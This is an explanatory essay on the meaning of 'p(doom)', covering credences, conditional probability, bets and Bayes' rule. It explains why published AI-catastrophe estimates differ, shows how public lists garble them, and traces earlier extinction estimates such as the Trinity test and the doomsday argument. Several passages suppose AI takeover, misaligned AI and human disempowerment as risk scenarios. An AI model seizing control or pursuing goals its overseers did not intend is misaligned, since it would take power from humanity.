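# What p(doom) means and where the practice of putting a probability on AI catastrophe came from

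## What does "p(doom)" stand for, and what kind of probability is it?

P(doom) is short for "probability of doom". A person who says "my p(doom) is 10%" is giving a personal estimate that there is a one-in-ten chance of artificial intelligence causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The term dates from a 2009 comment on an internet forum, and for years few people outside AI research and its surrounding communities used it. By the autumn of 2026 it was "suddenly mainstream", as the columnist Tim Harford wrote in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had just posted on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

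The 10% is a personal estimate, not the share of the population that will die or a measured rate like a valve's failure rate. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, calls p(doom) a "best guess" and adds that no scientific method exists for determining the odds. The word "my" therefore matters, since two people can have different p(doom)s without either having made an arithmetic error.

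In p(doom), "doom" names the outcome without implying that it is certain, as the word usually does in ordinary English. Someone whose p(doom) is 10% sees a 90% chance that the catastrophe never happens, and even someone at 95% leaves a 5% chance. A high figure also doesn't mean that nothing can be done, since most estimates already include a guess about how hard people will try to prevent the catastrophe.

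### The outcome and the AI terms around it

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Its permanence separates it from other disasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, reserves the word "catastrophic" for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. Its historical examples include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the influenza of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people. By this definition, an AI-assisted pandemic on the same scale would be catastrophic but not existential. Many people use "doom" more loosely. The campaign group PauseAI, in its *List of p(doom) values*, includes a new biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, or a social collapse after a cyberattack. Such differences are one reason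 people's figures are hard to compare.

Extinction is the simplest case. The other case that often comes up is disempowerment, in which humans permanently lose control over their future, whether or not they die. This would include a world where people live comfortably but AI systems make every important decision and nobody can take that power back.

Three more terms describe how doom might come about. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at almost all mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them at it. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that differ from what the people who built or use it intended. Grey and Segerie distinguish misalignment from misuse, in which a person wants to cause harm and the system may work exactly as designed. Either can lead to doom, so a p(doom) normally includes some probability for each.

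### The notation

The "p" comes from mathematics, where P(A) stands for the probability of A, a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain). A p(doom) of 10% means P(doom) = 0.1. Doom either happens or it doesn't, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and P(no doom) = 0.9.

A vertical bar means "given that". P(A | B) is the conditional probability of A given B, and the standard formula for it is

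P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), as long as P(B) is greater than 0.

The probability of rolling a 1 on a fair die is 1/6, and the probability of rolling an odd number is 3/6. Given that the roll is odd, the probability that it is a 1 is (1/6) / (3/6) = 1/3. Dividing by 3/6 rescales the probabilities of the odd rolls so that they sum to 1 once the even rolls are excluded.

Conditioning p(doom) on AGI arriving can change the number a good deal. Someone might give AGI a 50% chance of arriving this century, give existential catastrophe a 20% chance if it does, and think lesser AI could not cause one. That person could honestly quote 20%, which is their P(doom | AGI), or 10%, which is their P(doom) for the century (50% × 20%).

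### Frequency and credence

The formulas hold whatever P means, and philosophers have long argued about its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sorts their answers into three broad concepts: physical facts about the world, a person's degree of confidence, and how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim.

Frequencies are the most familiar of the physical answers. If a coin lands heads 503 times in 1,000 tosses, the frequency of heads is 50.3%, and anybody who counts will get the same result. But frequencies are hard to apply to events that happen only once. A coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is, and a coin that is never tossed has no frequency at all. Richard von Mises, who built one of the main frequency theories, accepted this, writing that the phrase "probability of death", when applied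 to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us". Arbital's *Probability interpretations*, an online explainer, gives another example, Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the 2016 election, about which a strict frequentist can say nothing rigorous.

Human extinction has never happened and, unlike a coin toss, cannot be repeated. If probabilities were only frequencies, "my p(doom) is 10%" would be meaningless.

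P(doom) makes sense as a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1 (many writers say "subjective probability"). Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of somebody who flips a coin and slaps it against their wrist without looking. The coin has already landed, but "50% heads" is still a sensible thing to say because it describes what the speaker does not know. In the same way, a p(doom) of 10% is a measure of how sure the speaker is, whether or not the future is already settled. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has given such figures himself, was blunter on CNN in August 2026. In remarks that Scribner quotes, he said that anyone who offers one is "just giving you their gut feeling".

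Few philosophers conclude from this that every number is as good as every other. The minimum requirement is that a person's credences follow the rules of probability together. The usual argument for this requirement uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone holds a credence of 10% in doom and 95% in no doom. If each credence is the price they would pay for a ticket worth $1 if that outcome occurs, they would pay 10 cents for one ticket and 95 cents for the other, or $1.05 in all. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they are certain to lose 5 cents.

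Consistency is a weak requirement, though. A person who assigns 0.01% to doom and 99.99% to no doom meets it, and so does a person who assigns 99% and 1%. Philosophers still disagree about whether rationality requires more. Strict subjectivists hold that it requires only consistency and proper revision when new evidence arrives. Objective Bayesians think the evidence largely determines what a reasonable person's credence should be, and the most extreme version of their view is that it allows only one value. Two people who have the same evidence and announce a p(doom) of 5% and 50% can therefore both be reasonable on the subjective view, but not on the extreme objective view. The subjective view also makes "my p(doom) is 10%" closer to a statement about the speaker.

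### What a bet can and cannot show

Philosophers since the 1920s have tied credences to bets, because people can state a probability without risking anything on it. On the classic account, a person's credence in an event is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A credence of 10% means a price of $10 for a ticket that pays $100. It also means treating odds of 9 to 1 against as fair, so that a $1 stake wins $9 if the event occurs.

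Measuring a person's probability by the bets they would accept works tolerably well for most events, but it fails for extinction. A ticket that pays $100 when everybody is dead is worth nothing to anyone, so a person who is 90% sure of doom should pay zero for it, the same as a person who is sure of survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end. Nobody would be left to confirm the result of such a bet, either. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, a bet on an event that nobody can verify cannot reveal a person's probability for it, and the betting account is to that extent incomplete.

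One way round this is to pay the pessimist first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan (2017), who thought the danger fanciful, bet Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on the danger of AI, that AI would not end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid $100 up front, so Yudkowsky could use the money in the meantime. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth on that date. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second wager on the same pattern, in which Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 in advance against $500 in 2030.

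These terms don't reveal Yudkowsky's probability that the world would end in time, because he had other ways of moving money between 2017 and 2030. If he had had none, and had cared equally about a dollar at either date, he would have broken even when $200 × (1 − q) = $100, where q is that probability. That gives q = 50%. Scott Sumner, another economist, asked under Caplan's original post how the bet differed from any other loan, given that nobody repays a mortgage after the end of the world. Since neither would be repaid in that case, q drops out when the bet is compared with an ordinary loan, and only the interest rate matters. Doubling $100 over thirteen years takes about 5.5% a year, and Caplan himself described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. Yudkowsky commented that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view of his. He had been losing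 bets and Caplan had been winning them, and he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of survival.

So the wagers are decent publicity, but they don't measure people's credences well. The betting idea still works as a thought experiment, since a credence can be identified with the odds a person would consider fair to both sides, whether or not any money changes hands. For p(doom), it may be easier to leave out money and picture a bag of ten balls, one of them black. Someone whose p(doom) is 10% thinks an AI catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the black ball.

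### Changing the number

A credence depends on what the person knows, so it ought to move when they learn something. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. It follows from the formula for conditional probability in two steps. P(A and B) equals P(A | B) × P(B), and it also equals P(B | A) × P(A). Set the two equal, divide by P(B), and the result is

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

Here A is the claim and B is the new evidence. P(A) is the credence before the evidence (the "prior"), and P(A | B) is the credence after it.

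Suppose it rains on 20 days out of 100 in some town, and dark clouds show in the morning on 80% of the rainy days and 30% of the dry ones. Then 16 rainy days and 24 dry days begin with dark clouds, so rain follows on 16 of the 40 cloudy mornings, or 40%. A resident who wakes up and sees dark clouds should therefore double their credence in rain from 20% to 40%, which still leaves rain less likely than not.

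A visitor who arrived believing that it rains there every other day would look at the same sky and, by the same calculation, go from 50% to about 73%. Both people have used the rule correctly, but they disagree because they started with different probabilities, and the rule doesn't specify which one to start with. A few months of rain records would settle the disagreement. No such records exist for AI catastrophe, so the prior is a judgement, and so is the estimate of how much more likely the evidence would be if we were heading for disaster. People also dispute whether anyone can ever check the resulting number.

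### How far apart the public figures are

Prominent people have given estimates across nearly the whole scale. In April 2024, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* listed a figure below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and was then at Meta. Yudkowsky's estimates run above 95%. A *New York Times* profile of 12 September 2025, excerpted in Currier (2025), opens with Yudkowsky telling the reporter that there was a 99.5% chance that AI was going to kill him.

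LeCun's figure of 0.01% is odds of 1 to 9,999, and Yudkowsky's 99.5% is odds of 199 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, you update odds by multiplying them by the number of times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Moving someone from LeCun's figure to Yudkowsky's would therefore take evidence about two million times as likely in a world headed for doom as in one that is not. Ordinary news about AI is far weaker evidence than that, which may partly explain why the two camps can watch the same events for years without converging.

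Neither man treats the figure as precise. LeCun has since said that any guess is a wild one, though he still rates doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (quoted by Scribner). A footnote to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses "concerns with the practice of trying to assign a 'p(doom)'".

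## Why can two people who agree about AI give different numbers?

Imagine two friends, Ana and Ben, who agree about everything to do with AI. Both give a 60% chance that somebody builds AGI by 2040. If that happens, they see a 20% chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans against human wishes. They think a takeover is as likely as not to end in human extinction. Even if AGI arrives and no takeover follows, they see a 10% chance that humanity loses its prospects for good in some other way, say under a dictator whom AI makes impossible to remove. In the notation of the last section:

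- P(AGI by 2040) = 0.6
- P(takeover | AGI) = 0.2
- P(extinction | takeover) = 0.5
- P(other permanent loss | AGI, no takeover) = 0.1

To keep the arithmetic simple, Ana and Ben ignore AGI that arrives after 2040 and any damage from AI short of AGI. They also think only a takeover could lead to extinction, and they count every takeover as an existential catastrophe.

A journalist asks them both for their p(doom). Ana says 6% and Ben says 28%, and both have done the arithmetic correctly.

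| What the speaker means by p(doom) | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 6% |
| AI takeover | 0.6 × 0.2 | 12% |
| Any existential catastrophe | 0.6 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) | 16.8% |
| AI takeover, given AGI by 2040 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Any existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2040 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 | 28% |

The 0.8 is the chance that AGI arrives and no takeover follows. Anyone who saw only the two answers would think Ben was nearly five times as worried as Ana.

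People can also give the same number while holding different views about AI. Suppose a third friend, Carla, is certain that AGI will arrive by 2040 and gives a 12% chance of takeover when it does. Her overall figure for takeover is 12%, the same as Ana's. But if somebody builds AGI next year, Ana's figure will rise to 20% and Carla's will stay at 12%.

### Which outcome counts

Journalists often change the outcome without noticing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) begins with researchers who calculate the risk of human extinction, but its next sentence gives odds of 10%, 20% and more for an "AI catastrophe". Scribner's roundup of figures lists a 10–25% estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, next to Elon Musk's 20%. Amodei's estimate is for a catastrophic outcome, and in September 2025 he described it as the chance that things go "really, really badly",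 which need not mean extinction.

A person's number can depend heavily on which outcome they are estimating. PauseAI mentions a study in which the same group of experts put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 3% and of a lesser AI catastrophe at 12%.

People can also disagree about whether a future in which humanity survives counts as doom. Suppose AI systems take over the reachable universe, some four billion galaxies, and leave humanity the solar system, where people live in comfort for as long as they like. That is a drastic loss compared with what humanity might have had, and it plausibly meets the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, but many people would call it a happy ending. Someone who expects that sort of future could consistently give 20% for doom and over 90% for existential catastrophe.

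Other writers use "existential risk" in the narrow sense. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says at the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that by "x-risk" he means only the risk of extinction from AI. He was right to specify this, because readers could not have inferred it from the terms "doom" or "existential risk" alone.

In a small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, 21 respondents chose the mildest outcome they would still call doom. The options included extinction, an AI that keeps about a thousand humans alive in a space station, and a bloodless takeover after which human welfare rises rapidly. About 80% of respondents, or roughly 17 people, did not count disempowerment as doom. The respondents all chose to take part, and they probably think about AI risk far more than most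 people. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 92%. The poll shows that people use the word differently, but it can't show how common each usage is among AI researchers or the public.

For some people, the answer depends almost entirely on whether disempowerment counts as doom. One participant, who put the probability of disempowerment given AGI at 60% and the probability of catastrophe much lower, pointed out how much this mattered.

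### By what date

The probability that something happens by 2050 can't be lower than the probability that it happens by 2030, since anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Harford describes a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

Many p(doom)s don't specify a time period. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of the AI company Stability AI, whose 50% applies to "an undefined time period". Surveys can omit one too. In 2023 the firm Amplify asked AI engineers for their p(doom), and 12% saw no chance of doom, while fewer than 1% were certain of it. According to Techopedia, Amplify noted that it had defined neither the term nor a time horizon. Two engineers who agreed about AI could have given very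 different answers if one was thinking of the next five years and the other of the next five hundred.

Dates also change when people repeat an estimate. Hubinger's statement of September 2026 covered the next decade, to 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes it correctly but then restates it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". If the risk is about the same every year, a 10% chance over the decade means only a 3% or 4% chance by 2030.

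A p(doom) figure depends on both the outcome and the date it covers. In 2025 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so the latter makes up at least three quarters of his p(doom). A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site where people have argued about AI risk since 2009, thought this share far too high and gave figures of 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050. The commenter's p(doom) was five times Buterin's, but they almost agreed on the chance of extinction by 2050.

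### Given what

People often give a probability without stating the condition it depends on. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) wrote that there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. His sentence states no condition, but Wikipedia's entry for him, citing a post of his on X, notes that the 50% applies if somebody creates superintelligence.

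For now, conditioning on superintelligence makes little difference to Irving's number. *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* reports that he expects full-blown superintelligence in roughly two to three years. If he gave its arrival a 95% chance, say, his unconditional figure would be 47.5%. But he also wants governments to pause AI development, and a lasting pause would bring the unconditional figure down towards zero while leaving the conditional one at 50%. Irving says the 50% is not meant to be precise and reflects how many basic questions about AI remain open.

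Other estimates depend on how hard people will try to prevent a catastrophe. Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, has a p(doom) of 40%, and according to his entry on the group's list, the other 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". Suppose a successful pause accounts for 50 of those 60 points. His probability of doom without a pause is then 40 out of the remaining 50, or 80%. A colleague who says 80% because they assume there will be no pause might hold the same view.

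An exchange between Paul Christiano and a reader shows how hard it is to define such conditions. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, had estimated a 15% chance that humans build AI systems that take over, allowing for realistic efforts to prevent it. The reader put doom above 95% if efforts to govern AI were absent or ineffective. Christiano replied that with no effort at all his 15% would become about 50%, and that if nobody ever made an effort, he might go as high as 80–90% for an eventual takeover. He also doubted that "no effort" had a clear meaning. A company that fixes a dangerous fault because it is bad for business has arguably made an effort.

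The reader then explained that the 95% applied to a different case, in which people do try to prevent doom but whatever they try is not enough. Doom usually follows in that case whether the problem is easy or hard, because the condition already includes much of the bad outcome. Christiano still thought they really disagreed, and he was probably right, since he saw much less reason to expect a takeover by default. But the gap between 50% and 95% is a poor measure of how much they disagreed.

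### Which causes

The best-known route to doom is an AI system seizing power. Misuse is another, and humans may also lose control gradually, without an attack or a clear moment of takeover. One forum commenter with a p(doom) of 20–30% expected most of that risk to come from an economy of many AI systems drifting away from human control. The commenter expected developers to manage individual systems well enough that no single one would seize power. If the question had covered only a sudden takeover, the commenter's number would have been much smaller.

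*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an essay disputing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, defines p(doom) as the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and puts it at 2.6%. It gives a separate probability, about 8%, that AI is used in other ways to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in the near future. If the two don't overlap, they add up to nearly 11%, so someone with the same views who counted both as doom would give a p(doom) about four times as high.

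People who haven't thought about the causes of catastrophe separately may leave some out. After his p(doom) changed a lot, the economist Noah Smith told the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom)*, that he had previously been thinking mainly about long-term superintelligence. He still thinks superintelligence is unlikely to kill us, because it would have little reason to. So someone's p(doom) can change because they consider more causes, even if their opinion about the original one stays the same.

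Yoshua Bengio's figure includes both misaligned and misused AI. Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told the Australian broadcaster ABC in July 2023 that he put the probability "that it turns out catastrophic" at around 20%. ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023) explains p(doom) as the likelihood that AI turns on humanity "either of its own volition, or because it's deployed against us".

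Bengio named two of the inputs to his 20% estimate. He saw a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a better than 50% chance that AI or humans would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25%. If he reached 20% by multiplying, he must have included at least one more step with a probability below 80%, most likely the chance that an attack would succeed. If all the danger comes from human-level AI arriving within the decade, 20% overall also means 40% given that such AI arrives (0.2 / 0.5). Bengio could have quoted either number, and 40% would have sounded much more alarming.

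### Christiano's several answers

Christiano wrote down a full set of figures in April 2023, after people misread the few he had quoted on a podcast. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of building powerful AI | 46% |
| AI takeover | 22% |
| – by systems that humans build | 15% |
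| – by later systems that AI builds | 7% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of building powerful AI | 20% |
| – because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as more destructive wars | 9% |

The 46% is the sum of three parts that don't overlap: 22 points for takeover, 9 for mass death without a takeover, and 15 for other permanent failures during a period of very fast change, such as a lasting dystopia or people "driving ourselves crazy". The 22% for takeover and the 20% for mass death can't be added together because they overlap by 11 points. Those 11 points are half of the takeover figure, so Christiano thinks a takeover leaves most people alive about half the time.

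Christiano could truthfully have given 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% as his p(doom), depending on what counted as doom. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, a report on the podcast, put a 50% chance of doom in its headline and gave his estimate of 10–20% for a takeover that leaves many or most humans dead further down. Specialists misjudged his view too. One, whose own figure was 80–90%, admitted having thought that Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%, which made their disagreement seem larger than it was.

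Most of Christiano's figures cover the ten years after somebody builds powerful AI, and he gives no calendar date for when that happens. By "most humans die" he means more than half, so the 20% is not a probability of extinction, although his own summary at one point uses the word "extinction" for the 9%. He also would not attribute all of the 46% to AI. If AI speeds up technology and a new weapon kills everyone soon afterwards, he regards the weapon as the cause. Many people would blame AI for that too, and they would get a higher figure from the same forecast.

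Christiano warned readers not to rely on any of these numbers. He said that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and that his numbers have "0.5 significant figures". Only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. Another commenter on his post gave a similar breakdown, with 31% for doom, 36% for things turning out fine and 33% for futures that fit none of the commenter's categories. Most people who give a p(doom) don't show how much of the remaining probability reflects confidence that things will turn out fine and how much reflects not knowing what to expect.

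### Hinton's two numbers

Two people who agree on the outcome, the date, the conditions and the causes may still give different numbers because they differ in how much they allow for other people's opinions. One may give an independent impression, which is the probability they reach from their own reasoning, while the other gives an all-things-considered estimate, which is what they believe after giving weight to what others think.

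Hinton gave two estimates in June 2024, during a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He said his own estimate of the existential risk was more than 50%, but that he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. After taking account of the opinions of everyone he knew, he arrived at 10–20%.

Hinton's higher figure, above 50%, better represents what a lifetime of work on neural networks has led him to believe. The lower one, 10–20%, is closer to what he would act on. Scribner reports only the lower figure, which makes him seem less worried, while the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes only the higher one, which makes him seem more worried.

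The distinction matters more when people collect figures. Suppose one expert's own estimate is 60% and another's is 10%. They talk, each moves halfway to the other's view, and both now say 35%. They still disagree about the arguments as much as before, but someone who didn't know about the conversation would think they had reached the same figure independently. An average of many such figures also counts some opinions more than once.

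### What happens to the conditions in public lists

Most people see these numbers in a list. The two best-known lists, PauseAI's and the table in Wikipedia's article on p(doom), both put very different claims in a single column.

PauseAI warns readers of its p(doom) list that definitions differ and that people often leave out the time horizon, "which makes comparing a bit difficult". This is an understatement, because the list puts one pull of the trigger at Russian roulette, a year of weekly BASE jumps and the yearly risk of a shark attack alongside estimates that may cover a decade or all of future history. Hinton's entry also quotes him as recently saying "kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity, but that isn't a p(doom), because a future can fail to be good without being doom.

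Wikipedia's table, as it stood in late 2026, gives both of Hinton's figures and labels them correctly. It has notes on Irving's condition, Bengio's inputs and Hubinger's ten-year limit. It lists 5–50% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, with a note that the answer depends on the definition of doom. But the conditions are in footnotes, so anyone who copies only the column of percentages omits them.

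Some entries are wrong even with the notes. The table dates Shane Legg's estimate of about 5–50% to 23 May 2025, but Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave it in an interview in May 2011. The 2025 date is when a Wikipedia editor looked up the page, so an answer from before modern chatbots appears as a recent opinion. The date for the investor Marc Andreessen's 0% is also when an editor retrieved the source, a *New Yorker* article published three months earlier.

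The entry for Holden Karnofsky, former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has a worse problem. The table gives his p(doom) as 10–90%, but he gave no estimate of his own in the cited passage, which comes from a 2022 post. He wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone "highly confident that AI takeover would or would not happen", by which he meant odds above 90% or below 10%. He was also discussing only takeover, on the assumption that very powerful AI arrived soon. PauseAI's list, ordered from highest to lowest, places him next to Mostaque's 50%, as though he had said that doom was about as likely as not.

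Two other entries in Wikipedia's table began as words. The table lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at ">0%", with the notes "Big enough to take seriously" for Altman and "Worth researching really carefully" for Hassabis. Readers can learn something from these remarks about what the two men think should be done, whereas almost everyone on the list could agree to ">0%".

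Some people who gave a number were never sure what they were estimating. In the essay *Varieties of Doom*, the author recalls giving a p(doom) of 12% in private conversation, with the caveat that "doom" seemed to combine several different concepts, and feeling that the term didn't match any specific belief. Someone compiling a list of estimates could not have recovered the missing date and definition by asking, because the 12% never had any.

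## Who put a probability on human extinction before the term existed?

People estimated the odds of human extinction for decades before anyone wrote "p(doom)", and very few of those estimates were about AI. One of the oldest figures still quoted is about the atomic bomb and may come from a misunderstanding.

### The atomic bomb and "three in a million"

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller came into an office in Berkeley, where about eight people were working on the theory of the bomb, and asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei can react with each other and release energy. If a bomb started that reaction, and it heated the surrounding air enough to keep going, the fire might spread around the planet. Hans Bethe, who later headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division, told the story to the science journalist John Horgan in the early 1990s.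 According to the transcript in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Robert Oppenheimer went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski later did better calculations at Los Alamos. At the first test, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, to relieve the tension.

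The physicists didn't need a probability for any of this. They compared the energy that burning air would gain from the reaction with the energy it would lose, and found that the losses were greater by a margin they called a safety factor. Any remaining danger came from the chance that they had made a mistake or left something out, which a safety factor doesn't measure.

The famous number appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck wrote about a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*. In Horgan's account of her article, Compton approved the test after calculating the odds of disaster at "slightly less" than one in three million. In Nautilus's account, he decided that the project should go ahead only if the calculated chance was below three in a million, and the scientists' estimate allegedly met that standard. Nautilus's figure is nine times as large as Horgan's. It is also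 a limit rather than an estimate, so someone could set it while believing that the true chance is zero.

Bethe rejected the story altogether. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. Just after the war he had been a little more cautious, telling a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. The passage from Buck's article in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also has Compton worrying about hydrogen nuclei, whereas Bethe remembered Teller asking about nitrogen.

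A novelist's report of a conversation, published fourteen years after the test, is weak evidence that any physicist gave those odds beforehand. Compton may still have had some such figure in mind, since Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw his calculations and went on worrying. The figure later circulated without any mention of the novelist. In 2001 John Clark wrote on the Extropians mailing list, where technology enthusiasts discussed the far future, that he had heard "3 parts in a million too" but couldn't remember where.

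### What I. J. Good gave odds on

The British statistician I. J. Good looks like a more promising forerunner of p(doom), since he wrote about machines that surpass humans and believed in putting probabilities on almost anything. According to a book extract in Gizmodo, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability. He avoided zero because, under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a prior of zero.

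In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

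Good's better-than-even odds were on superintelligence arriving by 2000, not on extinction. He even opened the paper with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He acknowledged the danger in a proviso: the machine would be the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's essay *The coming technological singularity* quotes the proviso, but the collection of Good's sayings on organism.earth stops just before it, which makes him sound much less worried than he was. In a 1959 lecture, he had already named "the extermination of the human race" as one possible outcome of the explosion and utopia as the other, without giving odds on either.

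Alan Turing came closer to forecasting an AI takeover. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes him as writing in 1951 that it "seems probable" that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control". He put no numerical probability or date on this, and left open what the machines would then do with us.

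### The doomsday argument

In the early 1980s the astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of an argument that you should raise whatever probability you already give to human extinction from all causes, perhaps enormously, because of when you were born. The argument doesn't depend on any particular danger. Carter didn't publish it, and according to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, the philosopher John Leslie was the first to explain it in print, in 1989.

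Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* introduces the argument with a thought experiment. There are a hundred cubicles, numbered 1 to 100 on the outside. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one person comes into existence in each cubicle. If it lands tails, only cubicles 1 to 10 get a person. You find yourself in a cubicle, knowing all this but not how the coin landed or what your number is. Heads and tails seem equally likely.

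Then you open the door and find that you are in cubicle 7. If only ten people exist, you had a 1 in 10 chance of being there, and if a hundred exist, you had a 1 in 100 chance. Being in cubicle 7 is therefore ten times as likely if the coin landed tails and only ten people exist. The odds of tails go from 1:1 to 10:1, so you should now be about 91% confident that there are only ten people.

To apply this to humanity, replace the cubicle number with your birth rank, meaning your place in the order of all humans ever born. Estimates vary, but yours is somewhere near 100 billion. Suppose there are only two possibilities:

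- Doom soon: 200 billion humans will ever live.
- Doom late: 200 trillion humans will ever live.

Say that after considering wars, asteroids, pandemics and so on, you give doom soon 1% and doom late 99%. Now assume that you are equally likely to be any of the humans who ever live, which Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption. The chance of having your particular birth rank is then 1 in 200 billion if doom comes soon and 1 in 200 trillion if it comes late. It is 1,000 times as likely in the first case, and Bayes' rule gives

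P(doom soon | birth rank) = (0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1) = 10 / 10.99 ≈ 0.91.

The argument raises a 1% risk to 91% without any new evidence about wars or asteroids. Your exact birth rank makes no difference as long as it is below 200 billion. Bostrom's illustrative prior of 5% rises to 98%. Doom late is the likelier outcome only if the prior for early doom is below about 0.1%.

The argument is based on the number of births rather than years, so "soon" is imprecise. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, the next 100 billion people would take more than 700 years to be born. Bostrom's primer pairs the total of 200 billion with extinction within a century, which would require annual births to increase several times over.

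#### Why the calculation may cancel out

The best-known objection goes back to the philosopher Dennis Dieks. *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (Kopf, Krtouš and Page, 1994) and *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) develop it. The calculation above counts your birth rank as evidence but not your existence. A history with 200 trillion people gives you 1,000 times as many chances to exist as one with 200 billion. If your existence counts as evidence, it favours doom late by a factor of 1,000, which exactly cancels the factor by which your birth rank favours doom soon.

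The odds of doom soon against doom late start at 1:99. Counting your existence as evidence changes them to 1:99,000. Counting your birth rank as well multiplies the first number by 1,000, which returns the odds to 1:99, or a 1% chance of doom soon.

Kopf and his co-authors compare this to two roads, a short one and a long one. Suppose someone picks a house at random from all the houses on both roads, and it is the third from the north end of its road. Each road has exactly one such house, so its position doesn't help determine which road it is on.

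Leslie rejected this objection. In a reply that Kopf and colleagues quote, he argued against picturing people before birth as "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied". A house exists before anyone picks it, but nobody was waiting before birth to see whether the universe would have room for them. On Leslie's view, you can't count yourself lucky to exist, so the factor of 1,000 in favour of doom late doesn't apply.

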